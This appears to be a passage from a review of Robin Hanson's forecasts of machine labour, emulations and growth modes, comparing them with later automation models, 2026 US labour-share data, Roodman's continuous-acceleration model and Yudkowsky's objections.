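Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, thought that very fast growth and collapsing wages could not happen together. He argued in *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* that "workers are also consumers", so if wages collapse, sales do too, and firms that expect few customers have no reason to invest. He also doubted that people could live on their shares. He thought this idea was circular, because share prices depend on expected profits, which depend on customers, and in Hanson's account many of those customers would be living on their shares.

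Hanson replied on his blog that if capital and labour are the only owned inputs, any share of income that labour loses must go to the owners of capital. Producers could make what rich people want, and innovation works as well for elite products as for mass-market ones. His model also needs little consumer spending, since with the 3% discount rate from the June paper, the 45% example implies that roughly three-quarters of output goes into new machines and other capital.

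Ford (2009) answered with a scenario for the transition, using Hanson's four-year example. Unemployment passes 15% and then 20%. Frightened households cut their spending and stop paying their mortgages, and consumption and investment fall together. Hanson conceded that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive but denied that production had to fall. Ford pointed out that production had just fallen in the recession that followed the financial crisis.

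Ford was right about the transition, because Hanson's model cannot rule out a slump. It assumes that wages always adjust and that savings always go into productive investment. Ford also made a stronger claim, that an economy cannot grow while most workers' wages are collapsing. This does not follow, because owners can spend and invest the income that workers lose. Whether workers could pay their mortgages in the meantime is a separate problem. Ford wanted taxes to fund an additional income for most of the population.

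### Later models of full automation

Trammell and Korinek use the method in Hanson's paper for including a fixed input, and they credit him with noticing that machines able to do every job need not get cheaper to replace people. Rising wages alone are enough to bring about full automation eventually. If such a machine always costs $200,000 a year, and workers earn $50,000 with wages growing 2% a year, then wages reach about $200,000 after 70 years and the machine becomes worth using.

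In the main cases of the 1998 models, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages are harder to predict, because workers divide a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total income. The results below assume that inventors switch from making workers more productive to making machines more productive.

| Machines as substitutes for workers | Fixed input such as land | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
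| Close but imperfect | No | Keeps accelerating | Rise faster and faster |
| Perfect | No | Keeps accelerating | Stagnate |
| Close but imperfect | Yes | Higher than now | May rise or fall |
| Perfect | Yes | Higher than now | Fall towards zero |

Hanson's simplest model corresponds to the bottom row, and his version with human-only jobs is closer to the cases of imperfect substitution. Korinek has suggested that people may stay in demand for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. The review compares this with horses and sailboats. Engines replaced both in most uses, but total spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero.

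Wages can also fall without any fixed input, if robots improve so quickly that investors move equipment away from human workers and into robots. Under Trammell and Korinek's formula for this case, with Hanson's rates of progress and an exponent of one-third on equipment, wages fall about 10% a year, compared with 35% in Hanson's model. The results differ because interest rates keep rising in Trammell and Korinek's version, which raises the return required on each machine.

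Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) also ties wages to machines, using a model in which wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. If a unit of computing adds $1 an hour to output and an accountant's work takes 20 units, the accountant earns $20 an hour. Adding computers does not change this wage, because in the long run each extra unit of computing adds the same amount to output. Software that did the same work with two units would cut the wage to $2. In this model, Hanson's forecast of steadily falling wages therefore depends on whether the computing needed to do a person's work keeps falling, and subsistence has no special role.

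Restrepo also expects people to keep some jobs because growth does not depend on them. He writes in the paper that much of today's work "may never be automated" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Labour's share of income would still approach zero.

Other economists have gone further than Hanson's learning-by-doing example by modelling machines that do research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study two feedback loops. Progress in one field of research helps other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth keeps accelerating if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

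That result depends on how well researchers can work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises standard models for assuming that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. A million copies of one scientist cannot all usefully run the next experiment if each experiment depends on the result of the last. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though possibly later.

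### American wages and productivity in 2026

In Hanson's job continuum, labour's share of income falls as machines take more jobs, even while wages are still rising. Recent American figures are consistent with that early stage. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 53.0% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. After inflation, hourly pay still rose 1.0% over the year. On a different measure, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

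Most of the decline in U.S. workers' share of income came before modern AI. A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) puts their share of nonfarm business income at 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Automation may have contributed, but so could anything else that weakened workers' bargaining position or raised profits, and the total share doesn't show how much each contributed.

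Productivity growth shows little sign of accelerating. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year. Since late 2019 it has grown 2.2% a year, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. Trammell and Korinek found no sign of a takeoff in data up to 2025.

The clearest sign that Hanson's second phase had begun would be a sustained fall in hourly pay while output per person grew unusually fast. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, pay rose and productivity grew at about its usual rate. This is only weak evidence against a later jump. Wages in the job continuum rise until machines have taken a large share of the work, and in models where automated research sets off the acceleration, economic statistics show little warning.

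## Growth modes and the 2008 forecast of another great acceleration

The machine-labour models gave a reason why growth might speed up, and Hanson also had evidence that it had done so before. In *Singularity*, a September 1998 mailing-list message, Hanson (1998) called the historical trend the strongest case he had heard for a "singularity", meaning a sudden break with earlier trends. He added that the trend left a lot of uncertainty and that he would be much more confident if he had a theory of the next big change.

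He presented the trend in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which he revised several times until December 2000. Its main claim is that the world economy grows at one roughly constant rate for a very long time, then moves to a rate many times higher. Hanson called each period a growth mode. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he was the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long period.

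### Two million years in 54 numbers

Hanson took most of his data from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had estimated world product back to one million BC. Because nobody recorded output for most of that time, DeLong started from population estimates and assumed a simple relation between a poor population's growth rate and its income per person. The early output figures therefore derive mostly from population estimates.

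For dates before 10,000 BC, DeLong had relied on population guesses published in 1960. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates, of about 10,000 people in two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. A population that starts at 10,000 and doubles every 224,000 years reaches about 480,000 by 750,000 BC and 4.7 million by 10,000 BC, when there were roughly 4 million people. Steady growth therefore fits all three population figures, but there could also have been long booms and collapses between those dates.

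The finished series has 54 points. Hanson first fitted a sum of exponential terms, each with its own starting size and growth rate. For example, suppose an economy of size 1,000 doubles every 900 years and contains a new sector of size 1 that doubles every 15 years. After 75 years, the new sector is still about 3% of the total, and the whole economy grows about 0.2% a year. After about 150 years, the new sector is larger than the rest of the economy, and total growth has passed 2% a year.

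A sum of four exponential terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbola, a curve on which growth accelerates continuously, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Hanson could match three of his terms to hunting, farming and industry. The 58-year term matched nothing in particular, and seemed to be there only because the Industrial Revolution was too gradual for a simple sum to fit.

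He therefore tried a CES combination (short for constant elasticity of substitution), which joins an old mode x and a new mode y with the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the simple sum. The change is more sudden when a is larger and very gradual when a is near zero. The combined growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. Three modes joined this way fitted slightly better than the four-term sum, with an average error of 1.7%. The table shows the result from the May 2000 version. Hanson added the growth of animal brains for comparison, although it is not a measure of output.

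| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings so far or in total | Speed-up over previous mode | CES power (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | about 16 | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | about 150-fold | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | about 250-fold | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 | about 140-fold | 0.094 |

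With these numbers, the weight on farming rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, which is less than three doublings of a farming economy. The same change for industry takes about 430 years, or 68 doublings at industry's full speed. Hanson attributed this difference to farming having competed with hunting for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories, which supplied better farm tools.

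The date of 2020 for industry is the point at which the old and new terms are equal. It looks like a mistake, and Hal Finney, a reader whose comments appear in Hanson's reply of March 2000, at first took a similar date in an earlier draft for a typo. Because the terms become equal so late, much of the modern non-farming economy has to count as part of the "old" mode. Hanson tentatively suggested that the new mode might really be organised science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double.

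### Extrapolating to the next mode

Hanson assumed that the next jump in growth would resemble a past one. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups in the table gives a new doubling time of roughly nine to sixteen days. Hanson used less rounded numbers and got 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

Hanson's forecast of the doubling time shortened considerably between 1998 and 2004. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, posted in June 1998, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years, possibly within about 50 years. By March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) was writing of weeks. The abstract of his final version gives "days, not years", with the caveat that history only "weakly suggests" this. His 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* gives seven to sixteen days.

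Much of the change came from the choice of formula. On the same May 2000 data, the four-term sum gives possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, close to the June 1998 range. The two longest come from treating the Industrial Revolution as two modest jumps, of about 15-fold and 4-fold. In the CES version, these are one large jump, and industry keeps accelerating until it doubles every 6.3 years. The two formulas have the same number of adjustable parameters, and the total squared error of the CES fit is only 8.5% smaller, which is weak grounds for preferring a forecast of two weeks to one of four years.

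The date of the next transition was even harder to estimate. Under the CES model, if industry lasted for as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming had, the transition would already have happened, in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasted for as many doublings as brain size had gone through, the date would be 2072. A different count, based on how much each mode grew while it was dominant, gave 2067, 2075 or 2120.

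Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions for the next century with what happened. World product grew 37-fold. The four-term sum had predicted 35-fold growth. The CES model, which he preferred, had predicted 22-fold because it put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's final doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. He concluded that the timing estimates were less reliable than the growth rates.

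By 1900, however, the Industrial Revolution was well under way, so this tests whether the models can follow a transition that has already begun. Forecasting a new mode needs a harder test. Someone who knew only about the brain and hunting modes could have used Hanson's rule to predict that the next mode would have a doubling time of about 1,500 years, compared with 909 for farming. Someone in the farming era who used the jump from hunting to farming would have predicted 3.7 years for industry, compared with a fitted 6.3 and an observed 15. These are respectable guesses given how widely the rates vary. The second forecaster would have done worse on timing, because farming ended after 1.3 fewer doublings than hunting had, a difference of about 1,200 years at farming's growth rate.

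### The IEEE Spectrum forecast

In 2008 Hanson connected this history to his work on emulations. His IEEE Spectrum article compares the farming economy, which doubled every 900 years, with the modern one, which grows 60 times faster and doubles about every 15 years. The farming economy had grown about 250 times faster than the hunting economy before it. If the next transition followed the same pattern, he wrote, the economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

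The article's own numbers give a longer range. Dividing industry's 15-year doubling time by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives about three months. Starting from the fitted 6.3 years instead gives 9 to 38 days, which is close to what Hanson printed. But the 60-fold figure is correct only if industry's doubling time is 15 years. With 6.3 years, the jump from farming to industry was about 140-fold, and the range narrows to 9 to 16 days. The published forecast seems to combine the 6.3-year doubling time with the 60-fold jump based on 15 years.

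Either range would leave little time to adapt. The 2004 essay gives an example of a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, starting from 6% growth in 2040. Growth reaches a noticeable 8% in 2042, then 14%, 50%, 150% and 500% in 2046. Hanson warned that people who waited for proof before finding income other than wages might be too late.

Hanson looked for a cause by asking what the economy spends most on. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction are each a small percentage of a rich economy. He argued that even radical nanotechnology would only make manufacturing capital much cheaper, and such capital was less than 10% of American output. Wages account for about two-thirds of income, so a cheap replacement for workers would affect almost everything. In 2004 Finney asked how this fitted with Hanson's earlier paper, in which he had thought it unlikely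 that any single technology could quickly bring very high growth. The size of the wage bill is a reasonable answer, since Hanson had written there that such growth would require something that improved nearly every kind of investment.

Emulation was Hanson's candidate for the replacement. He guessed that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

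Hanson also predicted lower wages in the article than in the 1994 essay, where he had expected them to stop falling well above subsistence unless selection changed people's values. He now expected the number of emulations to grow even faster than output, so that wages would quickly fall to machine subsistence. An emulation would earn roughly enough for the rent on a tiny body, a few cubic centimetres of space, a few watts of power, an occasional spare part and a network connection. Some might have bodies a few millimetres tall, with billions of them living in a space the size of one skyscraper and paying rents that few humans could afford.

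Hanson also extended his earlier argument about selection, suggesting that if docile minds turned out to be the most productive, most of the population might be trillions of copies of each of a few very docile people. He offered no evidence that docile workers are the most productive, and it seems doubtful for research or management. Such a population would also require a great deal of growth, since even a trillion emulations using three watts each would need about three terawatts, not far below the average output of all the world's power stations today.

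### How much can a few transitions show?

The most obvious weakness of the forecast is that it uses only two jumps in output, plus a third if brain growth belongs in the same series. Hanson chose these modes after looking at the history, and the pattern depends heavily on that choice. If the 58-year term were a real mode, past speed-ups would range from about 4-fold to more than 250-fold.

The 54 data points also provide less support than 54 independent observations would. Hanson noted that his largest errors came from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. A plague or the fall of an empire can lower output for centuries, so several neighbouring points may all reflect one event. The average error of 1.7% measures only how closely the curve follows DeLong's estimates, which may be wrong by far more.

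Ben Garfinkel examined several long-run datasets in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), mainly to challenge a different idea from Hanson's, that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy until the 20th century. In the discussion that followed, he called Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative, but he thought it more likely that growth within each early era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its rate. He expected growth in the hunting era to be especially irregular, since human evolution and changes in climate probably explain most of that era's population history.

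A defender of Hanson can concede that growth did not follow smooth curves and still argue that it became far faster after farming spread, and faster again after industry did. Irregular growth between these jumps makes the size and date of another one harder to predict, but it does not make another jump less likely.

### Continuous acceleration

David Roodman's rival account replaces separate growth modes with a single process, in which the growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy. He set it out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), which he wrote in 2020 and posted on arXiv in May 2026. In his model, more people have more ideas, everyone can use a good idea at once, and the extra output supports still more people. His preferred estimate implies that each doubling of world product raises the growth rate by about 46%. Random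 shocks can delay or speed up the process. The agricultural and industrial revolutions appear on his chart as "gentle undulations" around a straight line.

If growth continues this way, output becomes infinite at a definite date, and Roodman's median estimate of that date is 2047. He knows infinite output is physically impossible, and suggests reading the result as a sign that output could still rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the system could collapse if growth destroys something it needs.

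Such dates have a poor record. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used a similar curve to predict that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day passed three weeks ago, with the population growing by around 1% a year or less. The hyperbola in Hanson's paper reached infinity in 2004.

The past century also fits poorly with continuous acceleration. On Roodman's estimate, the 37-fold increase in world output in Hanson's data between 1900 and 2000 should have raised the growth rate about sevenfold, apart from random shocks. But the growth rate has been roughly constant since 1900, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Roodman's model also has trouble with the Industrial Revolution. Fitted to data up to 1700, it gives only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as the world reached in 1820.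 Hanson's account fits both facts more easily, but it needs more adjustable parameters.

Roodman replies that constant growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Economic theory readily produces acceleration, while models usually produce steady growth only because modelers assume it. He also points out that if each of Hanson's modes leads to a faster one, the sequence still ends in a singularity. Hanson (1999) had already declined to extend the sequence that far in a mailing-list reply. From about four modes, he thought it "presumptuous" to project dozens more, but probably safe to project one or two.

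The two accounts therefore agree that growth could become much faster this century. They differ mostly about how much warning there would be. With continuous acceleration, the growth rate should rise over decades before it becomes extreme. In Hanson's account, it can stay steady for a century and then change within five years.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, objected to the whole method in late 2008, in a blog debate with Hanson that was later published as a book. He argued that past cases are a good guide when the new case has the same causes, as when students use their past essays to estimate how long the next one will take, but that brains, farms and factories grew for very different reasons. He thought an AI able to improve its own design would add a feedback loop that none of them had, and might advance far faster than any historical average suggests.

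Hanson thought such loops were common. In the opening post of the debate, he described groups of tools that help improve one another. These groups sometimes advance very quickly, but the bursts usually end soon. He had long considered curve fitting more informative than speculation about AI, at least for the near term.

Yudkowsky had a good point about the numbers, because nothing in Hanson's work explains why a new mode should be 60 or 250 times faster than the last. Hanson's own theory of machine labour gave a doubling time of 18 months in its main example, which is 14 to 60 times longer than the 9 to 38 days from the historical pattern. He could shorten it with bolder assumptions, but the result would then depend on those assumptions. The history is better evidence that a very large change in growth is possible than for any particular doubling time.

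### The forecasts so far

In his 1998 paper on machine intelligence, Hanson cites the historical trend in support of a "median prediction" that the economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025. That would require growth of 41% to 100% a year. According to Roodman, world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, a growth rate of about 3.7% a year. Growth would have had to become more than ten times faster by about 2025, and no such acceleration occurred.

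A median forecast can miss without the method being wrong, and Hanson said the uncertainties were large. His wider range from June 1998 does not end until roughly 2048.

The CES fit also makes a less dramatic prediction that is easier to check, which is that the world economy should have been doubling about every 14 years in 2000 and about every 12 years by now, on its way to every 6.3 years. Output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. The four-term sum, with its 15-year mode, came closer, implying 2.4-fold growth. Measurement may explain some of the gap, since DeLong's preferred series includes an allowance for new kinds of goods that ordinary statistics leave out. But there is no sign yet of the gradual speed-up that the CES model predicts, and Hanson's shortest forecasts all start from that model's 6.3-year doubling time.

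Hanson kept the general pattern in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an emulation economy that doubles about every month. As in the early papers, wages stay near subsistence and most emulations are copies of a small number of very productive people. Most of the book covers what those papers had only sketched, such as how emulations would work, live together and organise their cities.
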